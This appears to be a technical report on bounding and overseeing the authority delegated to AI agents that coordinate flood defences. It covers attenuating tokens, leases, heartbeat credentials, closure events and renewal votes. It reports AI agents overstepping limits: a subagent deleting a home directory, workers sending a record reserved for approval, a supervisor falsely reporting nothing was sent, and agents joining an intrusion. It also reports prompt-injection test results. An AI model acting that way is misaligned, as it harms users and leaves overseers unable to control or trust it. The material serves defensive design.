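| Conditional | The authority holds only while a condition is met | B may exceed the normal pump speed while mains power is available |
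| Depth-bounded | The delegate may pass authority on through at most K further steps | With K = 1, B may delegate to C, and C may not delegate |
| Temporal | The authority holds only during a set period | B's authority ends at 16:00 |
| Group | Several principals must authorise the delegation | Two approvers must confirm A as coordinator |

A single grant can combine most of these kinds of delegation. Temporal delegation is a special case of conditional delegation, and a full delegation with a condition is a conditional one. A's grant is scoped, conditional, temporal and depth-bounded, and it is also a group delegation if it takes effect only when two approvers confirm it. Full delegation is a poor choice for a coordinator. Ibrahim and Li equate it with impersonation and want agents to have their own identities, so that a record can show whether the board or A gave an order.

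One design represents delegations as links in a graph. An agent may use a resource only if a chain of delegations leads back to a person who may use it and the agent is working in a context that covers the resource. For example, Bob, who is allowed to view an engineering folder, delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent can open the folder until the hour ends or someone removes the agent's session from the engineering context.

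In Ibrahim and Li's model, a time limit or another condition attaches directly to a delegation link. A depth limit of K requires a separate rule for each permitted step, which is practical only when K is small. The model has no general way to count approvals, so a trusted check outside it must count them before the link is added. Ibrahim and Li also leave the designer to define when one scope is narrower than another. This can be difficult even for water, since it may be unclear whether permission for a slow release from a large reservoir is narrower than permission for a fast release from a small one.

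### The attenuation rule

AgentCap, a system by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, avoids most of that difficulty with a stricter rule. Each of its tokens permits one action on one resource. Call the action a, the resource r, the budget b, the expiry time e and the number of further delegations d. An agent can derive a child token, with values a′, r′ and so on, only if:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

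If B's token satisfies the rule relative to A's, and C's relative to B's, then C's token also lies within A's limits. Every chain must end, because d falls at each step.

The resource has to stay the same, so A can't hold one token for "all pumps" and delegate only part of it. Instead, A holds a separate token for each of the three pumping stations and delegates all three to B. B then passes only the token for station 3 to C. That token might change as follows.

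| Proposed delegation | Speed changes | Expiry | Further delegations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board to A | 40 | 18:00 | 2 | Original grant |
| A to B | 20 | 16:00 | 1 | Allowed |
| B to C | 10 | 15:00 | 0 | Allowed |
| B to C, with more time | 10 | 17:00 | 0 | Refused |

B's own authority ends at 16:00, so the last request fails, even though A's authority lasts until 18:00 and the board would therefore have allowed someone to run the pump at 17:00. If C needs the extra hour, A has to grant it. C also can't delegate to anyone else, since d′ can't be below zero.

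AgentCap lets a child receive the same budget and expiry as its parent. Under the O'Reilly article's stricter rule, a subagent always gets fewer permissions than the agent above it. That is a good default for splitting up a task, but it would stop A from handing all its permissions to a deputy if A's connection began to fail. AgentCap's rule would allow that handover, though it would use up one step of delegation depth.

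Delegating a power doesn't remove it from the delegator. If agent B can change the pump speed at station 3 and delegates that power to agent C, both can change the speed, so the pump may receive two valid but contradictory orders. Attenuation, which limits C to powers B already holds, doesn't determine which order prevails. The grant should therefore specify whether an agent keeps a power it delegates and, if so, whose order prevails.

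### Budgets that several agents share

The rule also limits each token separately. Suppose A keeps its 40 speed changes, B has 20 and C has 10. If each token has its own counter, the three agents can make 70 changes at station 3, although the board meant to allow 40. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes the extreme case of this problem, in which two agents hold equally narrow permissions but only one unit remains. Both tokens are valid, and neither determines which agent may take the last unit. For the flood agents, that unit could be the remaining space in a storage basin.

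One solution is a shared running count. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the infrastructure, rather than the agents, tracks six ceilings: delegation depth, the total reach of the agents' actions, the number of irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combined access across domains, and computing cost. The ceilings can only fall along the chain. The infrastructure also limits each new agent's scope to the overlap between the delegator's authority and what the new agent's role permits. If B's role covers only pumps, A can't give B control of a gate by mistake.

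The limit on irreversible effects is particularly useful for a coordinator, because A can correct a pump speed a minute later but can't recover water that has already gone down the spillway.

A shared count works only while the agents can reach it. A can instead divide the budget when it delegates, keeping 20 changes and giving 20 to B. The total limit of 40 then holds even if the network fails. But A may run out while B is out of contact and still has half its changes unused. Dividing is probably safer where exceeding the limit could do serious damage, as with basin space, and sharing is better for ordinary pump adjustments.

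### Putting the limits into a signed token

The machines that enforce the grant must be able to detect whether anyone altered it on the way, and a digital signature lets them do this. Anyone who has the signer's public key can check that the holder of the matching private key signed the text and that it hasn't changed since.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposed an early scheme of this kind for AI agents. It uses three tokens. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations, and the third is a delegation token that authorises the agent to act for the user. The user signs the delegation token, which should include conditions such as an expiry time or an address where a service can check whether the user has withdrawn it. A service checks that the delegation token refers to valid user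 and agent tokens before it gives the agent access.

The scheme extends the standards behind most online logins, but those standards work poorly for chains of agents. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for letting an application into an account without sharing the password, assumes that a person is present to consent and that authority passes only once, from the person's application to a server. Developers who use it unchanged for agents either let the agent reuse the user's own token or give it a broad, permanent key. *AI Identity* also reports that no widely deployed token format carries a delegation chain that a server can verify.

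Three proposals from 2026 would fill the gap. All are Internet-Drafts, working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and they may change or lapse. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) would add a verifiable record of each delegation to an ordinary OAuth token. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) would use the token to list the tools an agent may use and the values it may give them, such as pump speeds up to 80%. This draft is an individual submission that expires in December 2026 unless someone renews it. *Agent Delegation Chain* (IETF, 2026) combines existing OAuth components and adds a fixed procedure for checking the delegation chain.

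The details differ, but a chain for the flood agents would work roughly like this.

1. The board signs a token that contains A's limits and A's public key.
2. A writes a narrower token that contains B's public key, and signs it.
3. B does the same for C.
4. C sends a command to the pump together with all three tokens, and signs the command with its own private key.
5. The pump's controller, which already has the board's public key, checks each signature in turn, checks that no token exceeds the one before it, and checks that C signed the command.

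C's signature on the command matters because tokens are easy to copy. A thief who has the token but not C's private key can't use it. Another IETF draft, on delegated authorization, requires this proof of key possession from the last holder in the chain.

The controller can do all of this without contacting the board, which is a great advantage when the flood has cut the lines.

### What the pump still has to check

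A valid chain proves that the board signed the original limits, that no agent passed on more than it had, and that C sent the command. It doesn't prove that the command falls within C's limits or that those limits are still in force. AgentCap puts a gateway in front of every tool to check the rest. Before each call, the gateway checks that the token hasn't expired or been revoked, has budget left, covers the requested action and resource, and is being presented by its holder. Revocation and a shared budget need up-to-date information, so a pump that has lost contact can't check either reliably.

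*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a restriction in a token helps only if the system that reads the token understands it. If a spillway controller doesn't recognise the condition that the alarm must sound first, and skips it, the controller will open the gate without waiting for the alarm. A controller should refuse any order with a condition it doesn't recognise, and the board should test every condition in the grant on every controller before the flood season.

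AgentCap lets a policy require one step before another by checking that the agent holds a valid token for the earlier step. But an agent can hold permission to sound the alarm without having sounded it, so the spillway needs a signal from the siren itself.

Conditions that are each reasonable can also combine to make a power impossible to use. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran an automatic analysis of a policy for customer-service agents and found that no agent could ever delete a customer's record, because the power to delete required another permission and a second rule forbade agents to hold both at once. They found a similar fault in a policy for a bank. A coordinator might discover such a conflict only during a flood, so the board should look for conflicts when it writes the grant.

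### Do limits in prose survive delegation?

Most agents today receive their limits in natural language. In July 2026, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. Nobody had attacked the system, and the agents were trying to help. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as the kind of failure it sets out to measure.

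The MasDrift benchmark has 600 office tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. Each task combines work that the agents should do with actions that the user has reserved for later approval. For example, the agents should check a batch of payments and prepare it for approval, but must not pay anyone. The agents have the tools for the reserved actions throughout the task. The researchers gave the tasks to single agents, to networks of two to eight equal agents, and to hierarchies in which one to three levels of supervisors directed the workers. These are the averages for five models.

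| Arrangement | Tasks with an unauthorised action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Equal agents | 0.7% | 86.1% |
| One level of supervisors | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| Two levels | 11.7% | 98.1% |
| Three levels | 19.8% | 98.6% |

The third level adds half a percentage point of completed work and eight points of unauthorised action. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hierarchy. The three-level teams made between 50 and 90 tool calls per task, depending on the model, while the equal agents made between 7 and 16, so the hierarchies had many more chances to go wrong. Workers in hierarchies also had to complete their assignment "end-to-end" with all the relevant tools while staying within its scope, whereas the single agent received a reminder to stay within what the user had asked for. The pressure on workers to finish may explain some of the gap.

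The researchers also used another language model to judge whether the messages between agents kept the user's limit intact. When a limit was lost or weakened, it happened at the first handoff 88% of the time. The supervisors' instructions already required a heading for the user's limits in every assignment, so a good template isn't enough to preserve them.

Losing the limit and breaking it were surprisingly separate problems. Teams running GPT-5.6 Sol lost or weakened the limit in 44.7% of runs but took an unauthorised action in only 0.6%. In Qwen3.7 Plus's three-level hierarchies, by contrast, agents took unauthorised actions in 33.5% of tasks, while the judge found a lost limit in only 1.3%. Compared with human labels, the judge missed about one loss in six, far too few to explain the difference. Most of the Qwen agents that broke the limit had apparently received it. For several models,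 passing the limit on faithfully would have prevented few of the violations, although Xu and colleagues put much of the blame on the restating of tasks.

The worst results came from mixed teams. When Sol supervised workers running the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the teams took unauthorised actions in 24.9% of tasks, compared with 1.0% for Sol alone and 9.4% for Nano alone. Sol tended to leave out the limits when it delegated, which had been harmless when the workers showed restraint, but Nano lacked that restraint. A board that plans to use a strong coordinator with cheaper station agents should therefore test that exact combination.

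In one of the mixed team's runs, a user asked for a child's immunisation record to be prepared for a school but not sent until a nurse had reviewed it. The top supervisor passed this on correctly to two team supervisors. One of them forwarded an empty message to its two workers, which worked out the goal and each sent the record to the school. The other team, which had received the restriction, stopped at a draft. The top supervisor then reported that nothing had been sent.

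### What enforcement outside the model adds

Xu and colleagues tested two ways to enforce the limits in software. In both, a separate model turned the user's request into a rule for each tool: allowed now, allowed after approval, or never allowed. A monitor checked every call before it took effect. Under the "source" method, the monitor always used the rules from the original request. Under the "chain" method, each handoff carried a copy of the rules that another model could narrow but never widen.

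The chain method stopped nearly all unauthorised actions, but it also blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the work required, and completion fell by as much as 36.3 points. The model that narrowed the rules was given the next agent's assignment but not the original request, and it often removed permissions that the agent later needed. The source method never lowered completion by more than 4.5 points. Unauthorised actions fell in every configuration, for example from 12.5% to 2.0% in the mixed teams.

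Most of the remaining violations happened because the experiment automatically approved every request for confirmation. When the researchers recalculated the results as if the user had refused every request, unauthorised actions fell to 0.1% or less. Completion fell by at most about one further point, except with Sol, where it fell by almost six. A human answering these requests would get a result somewhere in between.

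In these results, attenuation prevented agents from passing on too much authority, as it is meant to, but it can't ensure that they pass on enough. B might let C change the pump speed but forget to include the inlet valve, which would leave C with a valid but useless grant. The flood agents can use both methods. Signed chains would establish who may give an order, and each gate and pump would keep a copy of the board's original limits. Delegating agents should pass on a standard bundle of permissions for each station, tested beforehand by the board, rather than decide on each permission during the flood. The board can also write its rules by hand, so no model has to interpret them.

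Outside enforcement also helps when someone attacks the agents. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads. AgentCap cut the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% for GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero for GPT-5.4, while completion of ordinary tasks fell by 3.1 and 7.2 points respectively. It also rejected all nine attempts to enlarge delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session, though this was a small test that the researchers devised themselves.

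Some of the attacks that still worked against GPT-4o aimed only to make the agent write something, which a check on tools can't prevent. This matters a great deal for a coordinator, because it works mainly by giving orders. In AgentCap, a message gives its recipient no new authority, and the gateway checks the recipient's actions against the recipient's own tokens. If A tells a reservoir agent to open a gate, the gateway applies the reservoir agent's ordinary permission to operate its own gate and doesn't check A's limits. To enforce those limits, the flood agents would have to attach A's grant to every order, and the gate's controller would have to check the order against both A's limits and the reservoir agent's.

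## Setting the time limit and the terms of renewal

A's grant ends at 18:00. The board chose that time before anyone knew how long the flood would last, so it is a guess. A may still have authority after the river has fallen, or lose it while the river is still rising.

A grant can also end by itself if the board gives A a lease, which lapses unless someone keeps renewing it, or names an event that closes the task.

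| How the grant ends | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At a clock time | 18:00 | The board has to guess how long the crisis will last |
| When renewal stops | Ten minutes after A's last renewal | A broken connection ends the grant too |
| When an event closes the task | The river has stayed below three metres for half an hour | Someone has to detect the event and tell the gates |

These endings combine easily. A can hold a ten-minute lease that nobody may extend past 18:00, and lose it earlier if the river falls. The board can then set the clock time a little late, because one of the other endings will usually come first. The gates and pumps have to enforce whichever ending applies, since A may not notice that its authority has ended.

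### Time limits along the chain

Under AgentCap's attenuation rule, B's authority can't outlast A's. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) makes this a general principle for agents that work inside companies. Every permission has its own time-to-live, which must be finite and no longer than that of the agent above. If an agent needs authority for longer, the agent above re-delegates it repeatedly, and the system logs each renewal.

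There is a trap here, because a time-to-live is a length of time and not a moment. Suppose A, whose six hours began at noon, gives B six hours at 17:00. B's period is no longer than A's, yet it runs until 23:00. Tallam's design catches this with a second check. Before each action, the system discards every expired permission along the chain, and it allows the action only if every link still holds the permission required. B's authority therefore disappears at 18:00 along with A's. A pump that looked only at B's own token would miss the problem, so it is safer to write end times into the tokens and compare those. (Tallam tested the program that makes these decisions, but not a full system with live agents.)

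Yakung (2026), in *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)*, an Internet-Draft for short-lived agent credentials, likewise requires that a delegated credential never outlive its parent.

The rule makes renewal harder in a chain. If A's lease ends at 12:10, B's authority must end by 12:10, however long B's work will take. Each time A renews, it must send B a new token, and B must send one to C. If one of these messages is lost, every agent further down the chain loses its authority.

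### Where leases come from

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed leases for shared file systems. Computers that share files keep local copies, which go out of date when somebody changes the original. A lease lets a computer rely on its copy for a short time. If another computer wants to change the file during that time, the server must ask the leaseholder for permission or wait until the lease runs out, so a crashed leaseholder can't hold everyone up for long. Leases of about ten seconds worked well.

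The board could run a small lease server that records who is coordinator and renews A's lease for ten minutes at a time. If A drops out of contact, the server waits for the lease to end and then appoints another agent, without needing to reach A.

A lease works only if the clocks nearly agree and the leaseholder obeys its terms. Gray and Cheriton's guarantee covers only non-Byzantine failures, in which a machine stops or loses contact but doesn't break the rules. A file cache checks its lease and stops using the file when the lease expires, but a language-model agent halfway through a long plan may not check the time, or may decide that the town's safety justifies one more order.

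### Keeping two coordinators apart

Suppose A renews its lease at 12:00 and then loses contact with the server. At 12:09, A sends an order to open a gate, but network congestion delays its delivery until 12:12. Shortly after 12:10, the server appoints D, another reservoir agent, as coordinator, and D orders the same gate to close. Each agent was coordinator when it sent its order.

Many distributed databases avoid this kind of conflict by numbering their leaders' terms. A leader attaches its term number to every request, and the receiving system rejects requests with old numbers. Engineers call the number a fencing token and the check a fence. A fence would work as follows for the flood agents.

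1. A is coordinator for term 7 and attaches the number 7 to every order.
2. The server waits until A's lease has ended, allowing for clock error. It saves the number 8 to permanent storage, so that a restart can't make it issue 8 twice, and appoints D for term 8.
3. D contacts every gate and pump, and each controller saves 8 as the highest number it has received.
4. A's delayed order arrives with the number 7. The controller compares it with 8 and refuses the order.

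A gate that D hasn't reached yet still has 7 as its highest number, so it would accept A's order if it checked only the number. It must also check when A's lease ended. If its clock is wrong as well, nothing stops the order.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, study a similar handover in agents that rewrite and replace their own software. If the system activates the new version and crashes before it disables the old one, both can act, a failure they call "dual-active promotion". To prevent this, they record the two changes as a single step in a central ledger. A restored backup also gets a new number and needs a new authorisation, so it can't resume its former powers. That would matter if the board had to restore A after a crash. The protocol passed all 16 of their crash tests and all 32 tests with competing requests, but they were testing their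 own prototype on cases they had chosen.

The ledger fails closed, like He and Yu's broker, so a gate that lost contact with it during a flood would accept no commands. With a lease and a term number, the gate can keep accepting A's commands until the lease expires, but if the gate's clock is slow, it may still be accepting them after D has taken charge elsewhere.

### How long a lease should last

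A long lease survives more failed renewals, but it also lets a coordinator that has lost contact with the board act for longer. Suppose each attempt to renew fails 5% of the time, independently of the others, and that clocks may differ by five seconds. With a ten-minute lease and attempts after three, six and nine minutes, the lease lapses by accident only if all three attempts fail:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

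A coordinator that loses contact just after a renewal can keep acting for at most 10 minutes 5 seconds. With a four-minute lease and one renewal attempt, the limit falls to 4 minutes 5 seconds, but the chance of an accidental lapse rises to 0.05.

A 5% chance per lease is too high for a six-hour grant, which involves over a hundred leases because each successful renewal starts a new one.

| Lease | Renewal attempts | Chance of lapse per lease | Chance of at least one lapse in six hours | Longest time a cut-off coordinator can act |
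|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | After 3, 6 and 9 minutes | 0.0125% | 1.4% | 10 min 5 s |
| 4 minutes | After 3 minutes | 5% | 99.8% | 4 min 5 s |
| 4 minutes | After 1, 2 and 3 minutes | 0.0125% | 4% | 4 min 5 s |

The last row looks like the obvious choice. It is almost as safe as the short lease and as reliable as the long one, and it requires only a few more messages.

That conclusion assumes that failures are independent, but in a crisis they happen together. If a renewal fails because the flood has knocked out a radio mast, the next two attempts probably will too. The chance that all three fail is then close to 5%, about 400 times the figure in the table.

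In that case, whether the lease survives depends on how long the outage lasts. The ten-minute lease survives any single outage shorter than six minutes, because an outage that short can't block all three renewal attempts. The four-minute lease with three attempts is only sure to survive a two-minute outage. The board should therefore find out how long its radio links usually stay down in bad weather and set the lease length accordingly. Extra attempts help with occasional lost messages but do little when a mast is broken. A second route to the lease server, such as a satellite link, would help with both.

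The right length also depends on what happens when a lease lapses. If each reservoir agent can run its own gate safely for a few minutes, an accidental lapse does little harm and the lease can be short. If the gates would freeze halfway through a release, the board should fix that before it sets the length of the lease.

### Heartbeats for a whole group

Renewing a separate token for every agent in a chain is clumsy. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) replaces the separate renewals with one signal from the agent at the top. Deochake, who works at the security company SentinelOne, is concerned about "zombie agents", subagents that keep using valid credentials after someone has shut down the agent that directed them. Ordinary OAuth tokens often last an hour, which gives subagents plenty of time to do this.

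If A directs B, the protocol works like this.

1. A derives a key for B from its own and issues B a credential tied to A's "heartbeat" key.
2. Every ten seconds, A signs a heartbeat, a message of about 168 bytes that contains the number of the current ten-second period. It sends the same heartbeat to all the agents it directs.
3. When B wants to change a pump's speed, the pump sends B a random challenge. B signs the challenge together with the latest heartbeat.
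4. The pump checks both signatures, checks that B's credential belongs with A's heartbeat key, and refuses the command if the heartbeat is more than three periods old.

The pump needs only its own clock and a stored copy of A's public key, so it can make these checks with no connection to the board. If A stops, nobody has to send B a message. B's last heartbeat becomes too old, and the pump starts refusing its commands. The longest B can continue is:

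maximum age of a heartbeat + interval between heartbeats + clock error = 30 s + 10 s + clock error

With the five-second clock error from the lease example, that comes to 45 seconds. The pump has to check one extra signature for each further level of the hierarchy.

Deochake tried this with five GPT-4o-mini agents that made continuous tool calls. After the agent in charge was gone, agents with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 more calls in the roughly 45 seconds that the test lasted. Agents with heartbeat credentials made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and then none, within the 20-second maximum set for the test. In a hierarchy of 49 agents on four levels, stopping the top agent locked out the other 48 within 16 seconds.

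The 48 calls show that a time limit doesn't limit the damage an agent can do before it expires. Software can send many gate orders in 12 seconds, so the flood agents would still need a cap on irreversible actions. Deochake's main result, a ninetyfold reduction in how long zombie agents survive, also depends heavily on the comparison with one-hour tokens. The gain over one-minute tokens would be small. The protocol's more lasting advantage is that A signs only one heartbeat per period, however many agents it directs.

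Lost heartbeats can lock out agents that still have authority. When Deochake simulated a network that lost 10% of heartbeats at random, pumps and other verifiers would have refused 0.15% of legitimate requests. Losing four heartbeats in a row should happen only 0.01% of the time. Most of the other refusals probably come from agents that missed their first heartbeat and had no earlier one to use.

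Failures that hit many agents together did far more harm. In another simulation, agents passed heartbeats on to one another. When each agent forwarded them to three others, about 11% of the agents couldn't be reached from the network's starting points, so they received nothing even if no messages were lost. Forwarding to five others solved the problem. But that network never changed during the simulation, whereas a flood can remove links one after another.

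If A's heartbeats stop getting through, the whole group freezes after 40 seconds. A can guard against this by sending heartbeats for future periods. Each one sent ahead adds ten seconds to the time the others can act after A stops, so three would raise the limit from 40 seconds to 70. A pump with a slow clock has a similar effect, because it treats old heartbeats as current. In Deochake's tests, a clock 30 seconds slow also raised the limit to 70 seconds. A fast clock makes a pump reject valid commands, which is annoying but safer.

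For equipment without a reliable clock, Deochake proposes numbering the heartbeats and having the pump accept only a number slightly higher than the last one it received. Under that rule alone, an agent could keep an unused heartbeat and present it much later, as long as the pump had received nothing newer. Combining numbers with clocks would be better, but Deochake leaves the details to future work.

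A larger gap for anyone who wants to limit a coordinator is that A can keep running, and signing heartbeats, after its authority has ended. If the board strikes A from the record but doesn't shut it down, B and C keep working. The board should therefore put its own key at the top of the hierarchy and send heartbeats to A, so that A's powers depend on the board as B's depend on A. Even this fails if a thief copies the board's heartbeat key, because the pumps would then accept forged heartbeats until someone could reach them with a new key. Deochake recommends keeping such keys in hardware that never releases them.

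### Closing a grant when the task is done

With a lease, the gates can check whether A is still in contact with the board, but not whether there is still a flood. For authority to end when the reason for it ends, the grant has to name an event that ends it.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a system for coding agents. These agents often get access to a whole project for the length of a task, although they need some files only briefly. In one example, an agent has to carry a timeout setting from one program file into another.

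1. **Grant.** A written contract gives the agent the first file at the start and makes the second available on request. It also lists files that stay off limits. When the agent asks for the second file, PORTICO checks the contract and issues a handle, a reference that works only for that file, for the permitted operations and under this particular grant.
2. **Use.** The agent reads and edits the second file through the handle.
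3. **Closure.** PORTICO runs the tests for the change. When they pass, it closes the grant, removes the handle from the agent's list of options and refuses any later attempt to use it.

In PORTICO, an agent can't close or extend a grant by announcing that it has finished or needs more time. Only an event from a trusted source can close or extend it, such as a test that PORTICO ran itself, a signal from the software that manages the workflow, or a human's decision. Reopening access requires a new trusted event.

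Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that issued the same grants at the same moments but never revoked them. Both completed all ten runs and stayed within the contract before closure. When the agent then tried to use its old access again, PORTICO refused in all ten runs and the other system allowed it in all ten. In six further cases, a model used a handle once and was then told to use it again after closure to change a file, alter the version history or send data over the network. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, and all six succeeded without revocation.

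Such clean results are to be expected, since the second system had no mechanism for refusing. They are good evidence that PORTICO works as designed, but not of how often coding agents misuse old access unprompted. The scale is also small, and Santos-Grueiro treats repeated runs of a task as checks on reproducibility, not as independent results.

In a supplementary set of 42 combinations of real software projects and models, agents completed 31 tasks with PORTICO and all 42 with a system that left access open. Some contracts closed the grant too early, some provided no way to reopen it, and some agents didn't ask for a new grant when they needed one. None of the 42 PORTICO cases broke its contract, so the 11 unfinished tasks were harmless here, but an unfinished task may not be harmless in a flood.

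The board faces the same difficulty in choosing a closing event for A. If it picks "river below three metres for half an hour", a lull between two flood crests could end the grant just before the second crest arrives. A longer period would avoid this but leave A in charge for longer after the flood has really ended. If the flood destroys the gauge, the event never registers and the grant runs until its clock time. PORTICO would enforce a badly chosen closing event as strictly as a good one. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers on such controls and found that every enforcement mechanism assumed an honest policy author and left mistakes in the policy unaddressed.

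Who reports the event matters as much. A would be a poor judge of whether the flood is over, for the same reason it shouldn't declare the emergency. The board could use two gauges outside A's control and let the duty engineer end the grant if the gauges fail.

Some orders will be in progress when the event occurs. Santos-Grueiro points out that unless a system rechecks the handle immediately before an action takes effect, closure stops only new requests. If a gate takes ten minutes to open, the board must also decide whether closure should stop it partway.

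### Who decides on a renewal

A lease server that renews whenever A asks would let A remain coordinator forever. Tallam's requirement to log every renewal would record this but not prevent it. The server can extend the lease automatically every few minutes, after checking that A is in contact and that the grant is still in force. But the grant itself shouldn't renew automatically when it ends at 18:00, because somebody has to decide whether the flood still justifies a coordinator.

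The easiest rule for the second decision is tacit extension, under which the grant continues unless someone objects. Article 97 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies this rule to the European Commission's power to adopt delegated acts, which change or supplement technical parts of the law. The power lasts for five years from August 2024. It then renews for five years at a time unless the European Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end of a period. The Commission must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the first five years end. The Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time.

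This is reasonable for a routine power when two large institutions have months to read a report and object. It would be a bad rule for A because it counts silence as consent, and the flood may have cut off some of the agents that would object.

Under a rule of fresh approval, the grant ends unless enough voters say yes. A missing vote now counts against A, so A has a reason to keep the others connected and informed. The danger is that the group loses a coordinator it needs because a vote came too late. The vote should therefore start well before 18:00, say at 17:15, and every voter should have the current gauge readings. A short extension to finish a delayed vote is acceptable if the grant fixes its length in advance and allows it only once.

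A simple majority can still renew a grant indefinitely, as legislatures have done with many states of emergency. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed requiring a larger majority the longer an emergency lasts. A simple majority of the legislature could keep it going for two or three months. After that, the required share would rise about every two months, to 60%, then 70%, then 80%. As the threshold rises, a smaller minority can end the emergency, so the government has to persuade more of its opponents that the danger is real.

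The flood group could use the same rule with hours instead of months. Seven of its eight agents would vote, with A excluded because it holds the power.

| Renewal | Share required | Votes needed out of seven | Votes against, or missing, that end the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Majority | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 60% | 5 | 3 |
| Third | 70% | 5 | 3 |
| Fourth and later | 80% | 6 | 2 |

In a group this small, raising the threshold from 60% to 70% doesn't change the number of votes required, so the board would do better to write vote counts into the grant than to copy the percentages. It should also consider that B and C have a stake in the decision, because their authority comes from A and they would lose it if A's grant ended. If B and C don't vote, there are five voters, and the four stages require three, three, four and four votes.

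Missing votes are a harder problem. If the flood cuts off two of the seven voters, nobody can get the six votes needed for renewal, and the grant ends even if the flood continues. The board can keep the six-vote requirement and let named people, such as the duty engineer, vote in place of those cut off. Counting only the voters who can be reached would also solve the problem, but it would reward a coordinator for losing touch with its critics.

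A holder could also escape the rising threshold by letting its grant end and having a new emergency declared an hour later, which would reset the threshold to four votes. To prevent this, the count should carry over unless the group has spent some minimum time, perhaps a day, under its ordinary arrangement.

### When the voters run on one model

Ackerman designed his rule for legislators divided by party, region and interest, so winning 80% of their votes is much harder than winning 51%. Seven agents that run on one model tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens this safeguard just as it weakens the approvals for declaring an emergency.

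Suppose the flood is over, and each voter has a 20% chance of wrongly believing that A should stay. The chance of a mistaken renewal depends on whether the voters' errors are independent.

| Votes needed out of seven | Voters err independently | Voters always err together |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.04% | 20% |

Moving from four votes to six makes a wrongful renewal about 90 times less likely if the voters are independent, but makes no difference if they always agree. Real agents would fall somewhere in between. They see different gauges and have different instructions, but they all receive A's case for renewal, and an argument that misleads one copy of a model is likely to mislead the others.

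Zhu and Wang's protocol addresses part of this problem. It counts approvals as independent only if they come from sources under separate control, so a candidate can't gather several approvals from certifiers it controls. The same rule would stop A from counting votes by agents it had created or could direct. It wouldn't help with two agents that belong to different organisations but run on the same model, because they would count as independent even though their mistakes are correlated.

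Before the flood season, the board can test whether the voters tend to make the same mistakes. It can give them a set of past floods, some still dangerous and some over, with a persuasive but wrong argument for keeping the coordinator, and count how often they make the same mistake. If they nearly always do, the board should count them as one voter and find the other votes elsewhere.

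## Overseeing the agent while it holds authority

The flood group can end A's authority at a renewal vote, but the first vote comes more than five hours after A takes charge. By then A may have given a hundred orders, some of them irreversible. In the meantime, someone has to oversee A and must be able to see what A is doing, question it, veto an order, and stop an action already under way.

Timing limits each of these. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says a person should be able to set the bounds of a task, see how an agent used its authority, intervene while the work is running and contest the result afterwards. A veto has to arrive before the commit point, the last moment someone can refuse an action before it takes effect. For a pump, this is when the controller accepts the new speed. A stop can work on a gate that takes ten minutes to open, but not on a warning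 that a whole town has already received. Questions can come at any time, but answering them takes A's time, so most should wait until the danger has eased.

### What the overseer has to see

The river level is a poor way to supervise A, even though it is the result that matters most. By the time it shows that A released too much water, the water is already on its way to the town. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish between monitoring results and monitoring the process, which means following the intermediate steps and the resources an agent uses. Process monitoring takes more resources, but they consider it essential for long or critical tasks. For A, it means keeping a live list of its orders, the readings behind them, its remaining budget and the agents it has delegated to.

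Much of this information could come from A itself, which is convenient but risky. With delegation, the board may also be unable to observe C directly. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent monitor its delegate and pass a signed report up the chain. B would report on C, and the board would rely on a third party's certificate that B monitors properly. But B chose C, and the signature proves only that B wrote the report, not that the report is accurate. Water defences allow a better arrangement, since each gate and pump can send its log straight to the board.

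The overseer also has to watch for coordination that nobody authorised. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation began coordinating, and about 700 of them joined an intrusion into Hugging Face. An overseer who read only the coordinator's orders would miss such exchanges. The flood group's message system should therefore record which agents are in contact, whether or not A is involved.

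### Which orders wait

The board can choose a check for each kind of order by asking whether anyone can undo the action and how much harm a delay would do.

| Order | Check | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate a town | The duty engineer approves it beforehand | The order stays void and the request goes to a second named person |
| Open the spillway | After the alarm, the engineer and the agents downstream have five minutes to object | The spillway opens |
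| Make a large release from another agent's reservoir | That agent receives notice and can halt the release if the dam is in danger | The release goes ahead |
| Change a pump speed or adjust a gate slightly | Someone reviews it within the hour | The change stands and a second reviewer takes over |

An evacuation gets the strictest check because a mistaken one could send people onto flooded roads. Prior approval would also be safer for the spillway, but it could come too late in a fast flood. A five-minute chance to object is a compromise, and it protects the town only if someone is watching.

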